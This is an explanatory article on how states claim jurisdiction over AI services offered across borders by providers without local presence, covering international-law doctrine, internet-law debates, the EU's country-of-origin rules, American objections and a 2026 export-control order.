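# Jurisdiction over AI services delivered across borders by providers with no local presence

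## What jurisdiction means when a service is delivered from abroad

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over people, property and events. It is simple to apply to a shop whose owner, stock and customers are all in one town. It is much harder to apply to an artificial intelligence (AI) service such as a chatbot, because a company can train and run the system in one country and sell subscriptions across the world without an office or staff abroad. If the chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, several governments may take an interest and want different safety rules. Some lawyers and officials think the users' country should set those rules. Others favour the company's home country, or one national or international rule in place of the local ones.

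In international law, a "state" is a country. The fifty American states also make laws and run courts, but the limits on their jurisdiction relative to one another come mainly from the US Constitution.

### Making rules, hearing cases and compelling obedience

Lawyers divide jurisdiction into three powers, because a state can hold one of them and lack another.

Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make rules apply to a person or an act. The European Union used this power in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law. A company with no office in the EU must follow the GDPR if it offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour. A rule is extraterritorial if it applies to people or acts outside the territory of whoever made it.

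Jurisdiction to adjudicate, which American courts call personal jurisdiction, is a court's power to hear a case against a given defendant. The court need not apply its own country's rules. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) gives the example of The Hague Court of Appeal, which in 2015 upheld Dutch jurisdiction over Shell and its Nigerian subsidiary in a dispute about oil spills in Nigeria. In 2021 the same court applied Nigerian law to Shell's liability for a pipeline leak there.

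Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel compliance, as when police arrest a suspect or a bailiff empties a bank account.

A state can have the power to make a rule but no power to enforce it. The Dutch privacy authority fined the website Locatefamily.com €525,000 for not appointing a representative in the EU, as the GDPR required. The authority then had to ask how it could legally collect the money, a question Kastlová (2024) took up in *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR*, written for the board that coordinates Europe's privacy authorities. She treats the company as American and considers the fine very probably uncollectable in the United States.

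### The *Lotus* judgment and the territorial limit

The leading case on this gap between rules and force arose from a collision at sea. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided with the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas in the Aegean. The collier sank and eight Turkish nationals died. The *Lotus* sailed on to Constantinople, where the Turkish authorities arrested its officer of the watch, a French lieutenant named Demons, and a court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a small fine. France protested, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law that permitted the prosecution. Turkey replied that it needed no permission as long as no rule forbade it.

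In its 1927 judgment the Court sided with Turkey. It held that states have "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws to acts abroad and to hear cases about them in their courts. It set a stricter rule for physical power, which a state may not exercise "in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty allows it. The Court found no rule against trying Demons. The effects of his alleged offence had occurred on a Turkish ship, which it treated as equivalent to Turkish territory.

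Turkey could arrest Demons only because the *Lotus* put in at a Turkish port. Had the ship returned to France instead, Turkey would have had the same right to apply its manslaughter law to him, but could not lawfully have arrested him without French help. Similarly, a state may have the right to apply its law to an AI provider with no local presence, but it cannot lawfully enforce that law on foreign territory without the help of the state there.

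Lawyers still accept the Court's limit on force, but they have moved away from its generous view of rule-making. The modern statement that English-speaking lawyers cite most is the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law, published in 2018 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors. It does not bind courts, though it often influences them. *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law* (Dodge, Roberts and Stephan, 2018), written by three of the Restatement's drafters, explains that enforcement remains strictly territorial under section 432. For rule-making, however, states now accept that they need a "genuine connection" with whatever they regulate, which is the test in section 407. This is closer to France's argument, since a government has to be able to name its link to what it regulates.

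The territorial limit covers much more than arrests. Kastlová quotes the data-protection scholar Christopher Kuner, who writes that a state may not investigate in another state to enforce its own administrative law without that state's consent, even if the company under investigation agrees. On that view, a safety regulator could not send inspectors into a foreign AI laboratory on the laboratory's invitation alone.

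Governments sometimes consent, as the Netherlands did when it let a Scottish court sit on Dutch soil to try the men accused of the Lockerbie bombing. A state that acts without consent wrongs the other state, as Israel did when its agents abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Argentina in 1960. Both examples appear in the Restatement's notes on section 432, which Argentina's lawyers reprinted in an appendix for *Petersen Energia Inversora, S.A.U. v. Argentine Republic* (2025), a Second Circuit appeal in New York.

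According to those notes, a state may also help enforce another state's law. It can arrest a suspect for extradition or carry out a foreign court's judgment, even if its own courts could not have heard the case. A regulator that cannot enforce its rules against a company abroad may therefore get help from the company's home government or courts, if they are willing.

According to Dodge and colleagues, customary international law puts hardly any limit on which cases a court may hear. France lets its nationals sue foreigners in French courts solely on the basis of the plaintiff's nationality, and American courts will hear a case against an individual who received the court papers while passing through. Other countries dislike these practices, but they respond by refusing to recognise the judgments, not by protesting that the practices are illegal. Some scholars think Dodge and colleagues understate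 the limits international law sets, and Ryngaert holds that it can at least potentially limit civil courts too. The dispute matters less in practice than it seems for a company with no property in the court's country, because a judgment that no other country will honour has little effect on the company unless it wants to do business in that country.

### Links between a state and an act

A genuine connection usually takes one of a few recognised forms. The most basic is territory, which lets a state regulate people, property and conduct within its borders. Nationality lets a state regulate its own people and companies wherever they act. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* gives the example of the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids American citizens and businesses to bribe foreign officials. A company normally has the nationality of the place where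 it is incorporated or has its principal place of business, even if its owners are foreign.

Under the effects doctrine, a state may regulate conduct abroad that has a substantial effect at home. The doctrine developed in competition law. If manufacturers meet in one country to fix the prices that shoppers pay in another, the shoppers' country may punish them. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog, the US Supreme Court applies American competition law to conduct abroad that was intended to have, and did have, a substantial effect on the United States. Other governments objected to this approach in the 1970s and 1980s, and Britain passed a law in 1980 to block the enforcement of American competition rulings. Many governments, including China's, later wrote the same principle into their own competition laws.

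The protective principle covers foreign acts against the security of the state or a few other fundamental interests, with counterfeiting and espionage as the standard examples. Ryngaert, in *International jurisdiction law*, points out that international law contains no list of the threats that count, so governments largely decide for themselves. A government that regarded some AI capability as a danger to national security might well invoke this principle. (Two further links, the nationality of the victim and the universal interest in punishing crimes such as piracy and genocide, have so far had little to do with business regulation.)

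Each of these links can be weak. Ryngaert doubts that a state has a real connection with an email merely because it passed through a server on the state's soil, although a New York court accepted that argument in a foreign-bribery case in 2013. He has a similar worry about online material that is accessible in a country but not aimed at people there, because the person who posts it cannot know every criminal law in the world. The idea of targeting addresses this worry. Targeting means deliberately directing a service at people in a place, rather than merely being reachable from there.

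The targeting and substantial effect tests can give opposite answers. A start-up that advertises in Portuguese and gains forty customers in Portugal has targeted the country without having much effect on it, while a free chatbot that its maker never promoted abroad may have a million users there. Kastlová notes that the GDPR uses targeting and does not require a substantial effect, so she calls its reach over foreign companies controversial in international law. Her objection is strongest for very small services and weak for a provider with millions of European subscribers, which would meet either test.

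Within these limits, each legislature chooses what triggers its law. Statutes often use the terms "establishment" and "nexus". An establishment is a stable arrangement, such as an office or a subsidiary, through which a business actually operates in a place. A nexus is the link the law requires between a business and a place before a government there may tax or regulate the business. Whether that link requires physical presence depends on each law and how courts interpret it.

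Because there are several possible links, more than one state can have a valid claim over the same act, and customary international law has no rule that ranks these claims. Under the 1987 Restatement, each state had to weigh its interest against the others' and give way where regulation was unreasonable. The 2018 edition dropped that duty because the drafters found too little evidence that governments followed it. Ryngaert agrees about the evidence but would still derive a duty of reasonableness from general principles such as non-intervention.

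In practice states mostly rely on comity, the restraint and respect that courts and states show towards one another's laws and judgments. Nobody can compel a state to exercise it. A legislature shows comity by limiting the reach of its statutes, and a court by leaving a case to a foreign court better placed to hear it. Woods, in *Litigating Data Sovereignty*, calls comity the answer, "for better or for worse", to disputes in which one country's internet rules affect another's interests.

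### Where the parts of an AI service sit

Digital companies have long served many countries from a few central sites. AI companies do the same, as Gmeiner notes in a Vienna master's thesis, *The Brussels Effect and the Limits of Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). But an AI service has more separable parts than most services, and each part can be in a different country.

Training is the long computation that produces the model. It may end months before anyone uses the product, and the company can copy the resulting file to any data centre. Hosting means running the finished model to answer requests. A large provider may host the model in several countries and switch between them according to load, so a user's questions can go to one country in the morning and another in the evening. The place of hosting is therefore about as accidental a link as the location of the email server.

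Lawyers call the company that develops and supplies an AI model or system the provider. It has a place of incorporation, offices and staff, as well as bank accounts and equipment that a court could order someone to seize. A deployer is a business that uses the system in its own work, such as a recruitment agency that sorts job applications with it. The user is the person who types the question. The person harmed may be someone else, such as an applicant whom the agency's software rejected and who never used the system or knew of it.

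The provider can tell only roughly where its users are. Paying subscribers give a billing address and use a card issued by a bank in some country. These details show where people pay their bills, but jurisdiction may depend on where they are when they use the service. The GDPR's rule for foreign companies protects people who are in the Union, whether or not they live there, so a Brazilian billing address does not settle whether the rule protects a Brazilian spending the month in Rome. People who use a free version may give no address at all.

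The other clue is the IP address, a number sent with every request so that the provider knows where to send the reply. Commercial databases match blocks of these numbers to places. They usually identify the country correctly but are less reliable for the city or the American state, which is awkward for a provider that has to follow one state's law and not its neighbour's. Providers also use IP addresses for geoblocking, which means refusing service to users who appear to be in a given place.

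A virtual private network (VPN) defeats this method. It sends the user's traffic through another computer, and the provider sees that computer's address. Someone in Milan who picks a VPN server in Toronto appears to be in Canada. Providers can refuse connections from known VPN servers, but the operators keep adding new ones, and many ordinary firms route their employees' traffic through VPNs for security. A provider that geoblocks a country has good evidence that it is not targeting people there, but some of them still use the service and are affected by it.

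### Provider P

Suppose provider P has all its staff, servers and money in country A but has subscribers in country B. A firm in B builds on P's model and sells the results to clients in country C, where P has no customers. The table shows the grounds each country could cite for regulating P.

| Part of the service | Country | Possible link to P |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training and hosting | A | Territory |
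| The company, its staff and its money | A | Territory and nationality |
| Subscribers | B | Effects, and targeting if P sought their custom |
| Firm that builds on the model | B | Effects, through the firm's use of the model |
| The firm's clients, and others whom the results harm | C | Effects only |

A has all three powers over P. It can make rules for the company, try it in court and enforce the judgment. B has a reasonable claim to make rules for P, and a stronger one if P sold subscriptions to people with billing addresses in B, but P has no assets there to seize. B can, however, order the firm to stop using P's model, because the firm's office and bank account are in B.

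C is in the weakest position towards P. When a client in C asks for a result, the request reaches P from the firm's server in B, so P cannot tell from the network or billing address that anyone in C is involved. The firm chose to sell in C and knows who its clients are. Unless its contract with P requires it to report where they are, P may first learn of the clients in C when one complains.

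## The view that the users' country or state sets the rules

On one view, country B should make the rules for provider P because P's subscribers live there. A government owes protection to the people on its territory, and someone who takes a dangerous dose of medicine on a chatbot's advice suffers the same injury wherever the company has its offices. P also chose to take money from people in B, so it can pay to comply with B's rules or leave if complying costs too much. If P were exempt because it is based abroad, a company based in B would have to pay for safety tests that P could skip. P could then undercut the local company, which would have a reason to move abroad. Lawmakers have largely taken this side, and the EU's 2024 AI Act and South Korea's AI law both apply to some foreign providers.

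### Goldsmith's answer to the internet sceptics

The argument took its modern form in the 1990s, in reply to writers, the best known being David Johnson and David Post, who thought territorial law could not sensibly govern the internet. They argued that a web page appears in every country at once, so every country's law would apply to it. One country's rules would also affect people elsewhere, and whoever posted the page could not know which laws to obey. These writers wanted internet users and operators to govern themselves.

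Goldsmith (1998) replied in *Against Cyberanarchy* that an online transaction still connects a person in one place to a person in another, and is in that respect "functionally identical" to a transaction by post or telephone. Governments had regulated such transactions for decades. For instance, the US Supreme Court had applied the effects doctrine to London reinsurers whose conduct was legal in England.

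Goldsmith accepted self-government for default rules, which the parties to a contract may replace with their own. It works much less well for mandatory rules, which protect third parties or people whom lawmakers do not trust to protect themselves. Most AI safety rules are mandatory. P may specify in its terms of service that the law of country A applies, but a job applicant whom an agency rejected with the help of P's model never agreed to those terms.

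The sceptics' favourite example was CompuServe, an American online service with an office in Germany. In December 1995 the Bavarian justice ministry threatened to prosecute it for carrying discussion groups that broke German pornography law. CompuServe could not block the groups only in Germany, so it blocked them for customers worldwide. Goldsmith answered that spillovers run in both directions, since the foreign discussion groups were also harming Germany. CompuServe profited from its German business and was free to close it, and customers elsewhere could switch to dozens of other services. The ability to switch is less reassuring for AI, because only a few companies offer the strongest models.

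Goldsmith answered the complaint that online publishers could not know which laws to obey by comparing them to a factory whose smoke crosses a border. The factory cannot escape the neighbouring state's pollution law by saying that it did not know which way the wind would blow. A newspaper publisher is likewise liable for harm wherever it distributes the paper, because it can control where the paper goes. Goldsmith thought it would be unfair to hold an online publisher liable everywhere if it had no affordable way to control where its material went. His case therefore depends partly on the cost of telling users apart by location.

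Goldsmith defended only the power to regulate and took no position on whether any particular rule was wise. The sceptics also argued that the number of online dealings would overwhelm governments. He replied that more dealings mean more harm and so a stronger reason to act, and that governments usually work by making an activity more expensive, without catching everyone who engages in it. Post (2002) replied in full in *Against "Against Cyberanarchy"*.

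### Telling users apart by place

Goldsmith and Sykes (2001), in *The Internet and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, examined the cost of identifying users' locations. The dormant commerce clause is a doctrine of US constitutional law that bars states from unduly burdening commerce with other states. In 1997 a federal court relied on it to block a New York law against sending pornography to minors online, reasoning that a website in California had no feasible way to keep New Yorkers out. Goldsmith and Sykes replied that commercial software could already identify a visitor's country 90 to 98% of the time and the American state 80 to 95% of the time. Users could defeat the software with anonymising services, but Goldsmith and Sykes did not think this made the rules useless, any more than fake identity cards make drinking ages useless, because it is enough that evasion takes some effort.

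Goldsmith and Volokh (2023) proposed a general test for American states in *State Regulation of Online Behavior*. Under it, a state's internet law should usually stand if websites can cheaply and reliably find out which state their users are in.

For AI, the test works better for some rules than for others. P could use IP addresses to show users in B a warning, check their age or refuse certain requests. But P cannot follow B's rules on training data or pre-release testing for users in B alone, because users everywhere share the same trained model. P would have to train a second model, follow B's rules for everyone, or stay out of B.

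Goldsmith and Sykes also offered an economic argument taken from the theory of pollution. Suppose each sale of a service does $3 of harm to third parties. The price doesn't include that harm, so people buy too much. A charge of $3 per sale corrects this, as does a liability rule or regulation with the same effect. In principle either the seller's government or the victims' government could impose it, but the victims' government has more reason to, since the harm falls on its own people. Administrative costs aside, any charge up to $3 makes society as a whole better off, even though sellers and buyers abroad lose. A charge above $3 prevents some sales that were worth making, and a large enough one is worse than no charge.

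Goldsmith and Sykes warned that a government whose people suffer the harm from an activity but get few of its benefits may well impose too heavy a burden on it. This matters whenever the users and victims of an AI service live in different countries. If criminals use P's model to write scam messages to people in a country where P has few subscribers, that country's government might demand restrictions that harm P's users elsewhere far more than the scams harm its own people. A government whose people include both the users and the victims has more reason to weigh the benefits against the harm.

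### Yahoo! and the French court

France applied this view to Yahoo!, an American web company whose auction site carried Nazi memorabilia. Displaying such memorabilia in France was a crime. Two French associations, the anti-racist league LICRA and the Jewish students' union UEJF, sued, and in May 2000 a Paris judge ordered Yahoo! to make the auctions impossible to reach. Yahoo! objected that its servers were in the United States, that it addressed mainly Americans and that the order would violate the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects free speech.

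The judge rejected these objections in the County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000), dated 20 November. He agreed that the auction site as a whole was aimed mainly at Americans, but Yahoo! showed French-language advertising to visitors who connected from France, so it knew that it was addressing people there. He also held that possible difficulty enforcing his order in the United States did not remove his power to hear the case.

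Yahoo! also argued that no technology could do what he had ordered, so the court consulted three experts: Ben Laurie, François Wallon and Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's original designers. They obtained figures from the French association of internet access providers. Its members served 87% of people who went online from home, and about 79% of connections through those members had addresses identifiable as French. Yahoo! could therefore recognise roughly 70% of French users (87% × 79%) by IP address alone. The rest included French customers of AOL, who appeared to be in Virginia. Laurie and Wallon suggested asking visitors with ambiguous addresses to declare their nationality, which they thought would bring the success rate close to 90%.

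Cerf disagreed in a separate note. He pointed out that people could lie and that many would find the question intrusive. He also asked on what grounds a French order could require users all over the world to answer it. At the hearing, however, he accepted the panel's figures. The judge added that Yahoo! could refuse to let sellers deliver such objects to French addresses. He gave the company three months to comply, with a penalty of 100,000 francs for each day of delay.

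In December 2000 Yahoo! asked a federal court in California to declare the French orders unenforceable in the United States, which it did the following November. Yahoo! also banned items associated with hate groups from its auctions, but insisted this was voluntary. In 2004 a panel of three appeal judges overturned the Californian ruling by a majority, finding that the court had no jurisdiction over the French associations. According to Pinsent Masons' *Yahoo Nazi auctions case to be reheard*, Judge Warren Ferguson wrote that Yahoo! could not expect both to benefit from a worldwide audience and to be shielded from the costs.

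Eleven judges then reheard the appeal in *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre le Racisme et L'Antisemitisme* (2006). Eight found that the Californian court did have jurisdiction over the associations. But the other three, together with some of the eight who thought the dispute was not yet ripe, formed a majority to dismiss Yahoo!'s suit, as Opinio Juris' *Ninth Circuit En Banc Dismisses Yahoo! Case* (2006) explains. The appeal therefore left open whether an American court would enforce the French orders.

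France had made the rule and heard the case, but nobody ever established whether it could collect the penalty in America. Yahoo! did have a French subsidiary, which gave France a possible means of pressure at home. The associations asked the judge to make the subsidiary remove its links to the American site until the parent company complied. He held that the subsidiary's objections were too serious to decide in a summary hearing. The associations could not have made this request against a company with no French subsidiary.

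### Who could use this power

If French-language banners were enough for France, many other countries could have made similar claims on Yahoo!, each with its own list of forbidden goods. Goldsmith answered this worry by counting only the laws that a country can enforce. Tobago, he wrote, could pass a law that claimed to bind the whole world, but could enforce it only against people who were present or had assets in Tobago, or whom it could reach with another country's help. Most people who publish online fall into neither group. He thought the risk was greater within the United States, because each state must enforce another state's judgment if the issuing court had jurisdiction over the defendant.

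His answer greatly reduces the threat of a hundred conflicting laws, but he expected defendants like P, which have nothing in the users' country, to be out of reach. He suggested that governments could instead put pressure on people and equipment at home, such as internet access providers, payment companies and the users themselves.

The answer also favours large countries. P will do a lot to keep a market that brings in a fifth of its revenue, but if Tobago asked for an expensive test, P could leave and lose little revenue, and Tobago's people would lose the service. Tobago has as good a right to protect its people as France has, but much less bargaining power. A small country can get round this by asking for what a larger market already requires. New Zealand did this for some products by writing the EU's CE safety mark into its own rules. This gives its people some protection, but Europe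 then makes most of the choices about what counts as safe.

### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules through the market. Companies that must meet a strict EU standard to sell in Europe often meet it everywhere, because making one version of a product costs less than making several. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) builds on her work and argues that this is more likely for AI when the market is too large to abandon, its rules are stricter than those elsewhere, and its regulators have the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish violations. It is also more likely if customers keep buying when the rules make the product more expensive or worse, and if separate versions cost more than they bring in.

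An example with invented numbers illustrates how the last conditions interact. Suppose that P would earn $100 million a year in the EU before paying $20 million to comply. Maintaining a separate version for the rest of the world would cost $15 million, while selling the EU version everywhere would lose $5 million from customers who dislike its restrictions. Compared with leaving the EU, selling one version is worth $75 million and selling two is worth $65 million, so P sells one. If the restrictions instead lost P $30 million elsewhere, the single version would be worth only $50 million and P would sell two. If compliance cost $120 million, P would leave the EU.

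Before the EU passed the AI Act, Siegmann and Anderljung expected the draft to have a worldwide effect on some of the systems it classed as high-risk, such as medical devices and certain tools for managing workers. They thought this less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional, and possible for the general models on which other companies build products. They expected companies to offer a single version worldwide mainly because some rules affect an early stage of development, so offering different versions would mean maintaining two sets of technology in parallel from that stage on.

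Four years later the evidence is mixed. Gmeiner argues that offering one version everywhere is much cheaper for models that a company runs centrally and supplies over the internet. She points out that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. But signing does not prove that they treat users elsewhere the same way, and the code's duties are lighter than those for high-risk systems. Meta withheld the AI features of its Ray-Ban smart glasses from the EU. According to Gmeiner, this was because a company cannot redesign hardware after selling it, so compliance would have required a different product from the start.

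She also contrasts the AI Act with the GDPR. A company could usually comply with the GDPR by adding notices, consent forms and procedures around a finished service, but the AI Act's high-risk duties affect the training data and the design itself. A second version therefore costs more to build, which favours selling a single product everywhere. However, the duties may also make the European version less useful to everyone else, which favours building a separate one. The Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about* reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so nobody can yet observe which effect matters more. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?* links Europe's softer line to its wish for more innovation and to American pressure. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick,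 made relief from steel and aluminium tariffs depend on further changes to EU digital rules.

Published documents contain few signs of the AI Act so far. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that chatbot companies' privacy policies still use the GDPR's vocabulary, and that only the French company Mistral referred to the AI Act, in a supplementary document. That is weak evidence, since one would expect privacy policies to focus on the GDPR. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) found that explicit references to the Act were also rare on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Most of them dealt with who was responsible for compliance, and few with how to achieve it. Developers can comply without mentioning the law, so neither result rules out a Brussels effect.

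The effect is most plausible for work a company does once per model, such as documenting the training data or assessing risks before release, and least plausible for warnings, age checks and refusals, which a provider can switch on for European users alone. Better location technology, which Goldsmith relied on to make the users' law fair to providers, also makes it easier to limit European rules to European users.

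Where EU rules spread, people outside Europe live under standards that their own governments did not choose. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) calls this compliance without legitimacy and objects that a theory about how rules spread has turned into a claim about who ought to rule. Gmeiner argues that some of the AI Act's duties might well violate the First Amendment if Congress enacted them, but the amendment restrains only government, so American users cannot use it to challenge a company that chooses to follow European rules in the United States. She concludes that any remedy has to come from Congress. Supporters of applying the users' law cannot easily welcome this spread, because by their own principle American lawmakers should decide how to protect Americans.

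## The view that the provider's home sets the rules

The opposite view is that country A should make the safety rules for provider P, because P has its staff, computers and money there. P then has one set of rules, which it can read before it starts to train a model. A can also check whether P obeys them. Only A has the right to examine P's internal records and unreleased models, since other governments need A's consent to inspect P's laboratory. Country B can test the finished chatbot by typing questions into it, but B learns little this way about the training data or the unreleased versions.

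A single rulebook matters more for AI than for most online services, because P cannot easily train a separate model for each country. Suppose B forbids training on medical records to protect patients' privacy, while C requires medical chatbots to be trained on its own patients' records so that they work well for those patients. P cannot satisfy both laws with one model. P's engineers and shareholders live in A and cannot vote to change either law.

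### Johnson and Post's complaint

The complaint about too many rule-makers goes back to the writers whom Goldsmith answered. Johnson and Post (1996), in *Law And Borders*, discussed Minnesota's attorney general, who had claimed the right to regulate gambling on a foreign website because a Minnesota resident could open the page. They replied that any government, including Singapore's or Iraq's, could then regulate American companies on the same ground. They also thought that people deserve some warning when they come under different laws, such as the border post a traveller sees. People browsing the web usually get no such warning because they don't know where the server is.

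Johnson and Post argued that governments should defer to the rules that online communities write for themselves, rather than to the law of the provider's home country. A website in Brazil, they pointed out, affects Brazilians no more than a website in Belgium that Brazilians can open, so the server's location gives Brazil no special claim. Governments often defer in the same way to the rules of churches, clubs and stock exchanges. Johnson and Post made an exception for rules that harm the vital interests of people outside the community. They interpreted comity as deference to whoever cares most about an activity and understands it best.

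To conclude that the provider's home should set the rules, a reader who shares their complaint but doubts that users and operators can govern themselves must also believe that the provider's own government is best placed to supervise it. This is more plausible for AI than it was for the internet of 1996, because P is one company with one group of engineers, while a discussion group spread over hundreds of computers had no obvious home.

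### The country-of-origin principle in Europe

The European Union has made the country-of-origin principle law among its members. Under this principle, a service is subject to the rules of the place where its provider is established. Article 3 of *Directive 2000/31/EC* (2000), usually called the E-Commerce Directive, requires each member state to ensure that the online providers established on its territory obey its national rules. Other member states may not restrict those services for reasons that fall within the Directive's "coordinated field", which includes permits, the provider's conduct, the quality and content of the service, advertising and liability. The field does not include rules on physical goods and their delivery.

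A provider's home, for this purpose, is the place where it actually carries on its business for an indefinite period. Having servers in a place is not enough, so a company cannot change its home by moving requests from one data centre to another. If a company has several establishments and it is unclear which of them provides the service, its home is the centre of its activities for that service.

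The principle determines which country may make the rules, but not which country's courts may hear a case. Consumers also keep the mandatory contract protections of the country where they live. The Directive also excludes taxation, cartels, gambling and data protection, although the GDPR has a looser arrangement in which the data protection authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads on its cross-border cases.

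Another member state can still act against a particular service that harms, or seriously threatens, public policy (including the protection of minors), public health, public security or consumers. The measure must be proportionate, and the state must first ask the home state to deal with the problem. If the home state does nothing, or too little, the other state must tell it and the European Commission, the EU's executive, what it intends to do. In an emergency it may act at once and explain afterwards. The Commission then examines the measure and can ask the state to withdraw it.

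On 16 June 2026, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, confirmed that this arrangement is strict. French criminal law forbids making pornography accessible to minors, and the French media regulator, Arcom, had sent formal notices to two Czech companies telling them to check the ages of visitors to their pornographic websites. The companies objected that only the Czech Republic could impose such a duty on them. According to ACA-Europe's *Monthly Case Law Digest June 2026* (2026), the Court held that France could not apply a general criminal-law obligation to providers established in other member states, even to protect children. It accepted that a notice addressed to one named company could qualify for the exception if France had first asked the Czech authorities to act and had notified them and the Commission. Sousa explains in *CJEU* (2026) that the Court left it to the French judges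 to check whether France had done so. The law firm Osborne Clarke points out in *CJEU Grand Chamber clarifies the 'coordinated field' and hosting liability* (2026) that a state that fails to notify cannot enforce its restriction on the foreign provider.

Governments have learned to write laws that avoid the limit. In April 2026, Germany's justice ministry published a bill to help victims of online abuse, including AI-generated intimate images. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) notes that the bill relies on court orders in individual cases so that German judges can bind platforms established elsewhere in the EU.

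The same reasoning would probably cover a chatbot, which answers individual requests online and usually for money. Suppose P were established in Ireland and France required by law that every chatbot check its users' ages. France could not simply apply that law to P, but it could ask Ireland to act and, if Ireland did too little, order P by name to introduce the checks.

Member states accept this loss of control partly because they share minimum rules. Under Articles 5 to 11 of the Directive, every member state must make online providers publish their name and address, label their advertising, explain the steps of an online order and confirm the order promptly. These duties are modest, and most of the protection comes from other EU laws, such as those on unfair contract terms, misleading advertising and defective products. The preamble also makes the home authority responsible for protecting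 all the Union's citizens, which the European Union gave as a reason for supervising services at their source. A French parent who complains about a Czech website should therefore get the same protection from the Czech authorities as a Czech parent.

The preamble excludes providers from outside the EU. A company whose only office is in California can be subject to the laws of all 27 member states, subject to other EU rules, while a company with a real establishment in Dublin has some protection from the laws of the other 26. This gives the Californian company a reason to open an office in Dublin, where a European authority can reach it. Under this exclusion, the EU defers to a provider's home government only if that government already shares its laws and its court.

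### American objections to European rules

American companies have argued against the EU that a provider's home country should set the rules. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Legal Grounds for Challenging the Overreach of European Regulations on US-Based Companies* (2025) describes an objection in principle to Europe regulating companies whose only real link to it is that Europeans can reach their products. The firm imagines a company in Idaho with servers in California and website trackers that can monitor European visitors. That company may have to pay for a representative in the EU, keep European-style records and answer to an authority that can fine it up to 4% of its worldwide turnover under the GDPR. The maximum under the AI Act is 7%. Mayer Brown adds that some start-ups may give up on Europe because compliance would cost more than they expect to earn there.

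The example is weaker than it looks, because the GDPR applies to the Idaho company for tracking Europeans, not merely for having a website they can open. The objection is stronger when a provider does not know its product has reached Europe, as when a customer's customer uses the results there.

The objection resembles the American constitutional rule that due process, the guarantee of fair legal treatment, stops American courts from judging a defendant who has too little connection with the place where the court sits. Critics also argue that, as a matter of comity, Europe should hold back where the American interest is greater. They appeal to free speech as well. In 2025 the British politician Nigel Farage urged a congressional committee to use diplomacy and trade to defend American speech against European law.

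European regulators do not have to accept any of these arguments. Comity is voluntary, and the US Constitution restrains only American governments. A company can rely on the Constitution if someone asks an American court to enforce a European decision. Some legislators also want to let companies sue foreign regulators in American courts. In Europe, a company has to argue from EU law. Mayer Brown suggests contesting a national penalty and persuading the judge to ask the Court of Justice whether the underlying EU law is valid. A company that has not yet been penalised could ask the national authority for an exemption and challenge a refusal. Both routes leave the final decision to the EU's own court.

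The US government has mostly used trade law instead. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows the president to impose tariffs and other sanctions on countries whose trade practices are "unjustifiable", "unreasonable" or "discriminatory". In February 2025 President Trump issued a memorandum against foreign taxes on digital services. According to Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025), the White House said its review would also cover the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates competition on the largest platforms, and its Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content and other risks online.

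Bloomberg's *US Trade Wars Look Set to Ensnare Services Economy* (2025) reported that in December the US Trade Representative threatened to use "every tool" against European service companies if the EU did not stop "harassing" American ones. The companies he named included the French AI developer Mistral, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. In April 2026 he told Congress that he hoped for results from South Korea and Australia as well as the EU, The Korea Times (2026) reported. South Korea had already promised in a trade deal that its digital policy would not discriminate against American companies.

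The dispute escalated on 23 July 2026, when the EU fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act for steering people towards its own services. Trump announced a Section 301 investigation the next day. He predicted "a substantial TARIFF" and said that the fines on American companies would "be entirely reversed", according to Superville and Binkley (2026), in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*. According to TrendForce's *Google Fined €890 Million by the EU* (2026), the Trade Representative would normally still have to publish a notice, define the investigation's scope and invite comments, and on 27 July the public record contained little beyond the announcement.

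These measures rest on a claim of discrimination, which is narrower than a claim that Europe has no right to regulate foreign companies. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, makes the argument in detail, pointing out that five of the seven companies with special duties under the Digital Markets Act are American and that the penalties depend on worldwide revenue (ITIF, 2026). Defenders of the law can answer that the largest platforms happen to be American. Either way, a European AI rule that burdened Mistral and its American rivals equally would be harder to attack as discriminatory.

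### The June 2026 export-control order

A provider's home government can restrict who uses the provider's services. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department relied on export controls, which in AI it had previously applied almost only to chips. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, described this as the first use of such controls to restrict access to an AI model.

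The order applied according to users' nationality, which is harder for a provider to establish than their location. A Canadian and an American in Texas have similar network addresses and may have similar bank cards. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), summarising an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, explains that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on that scale, so it withdrew the models from everyone, including Americans. Users abroad lost access without any decision by their own governments.

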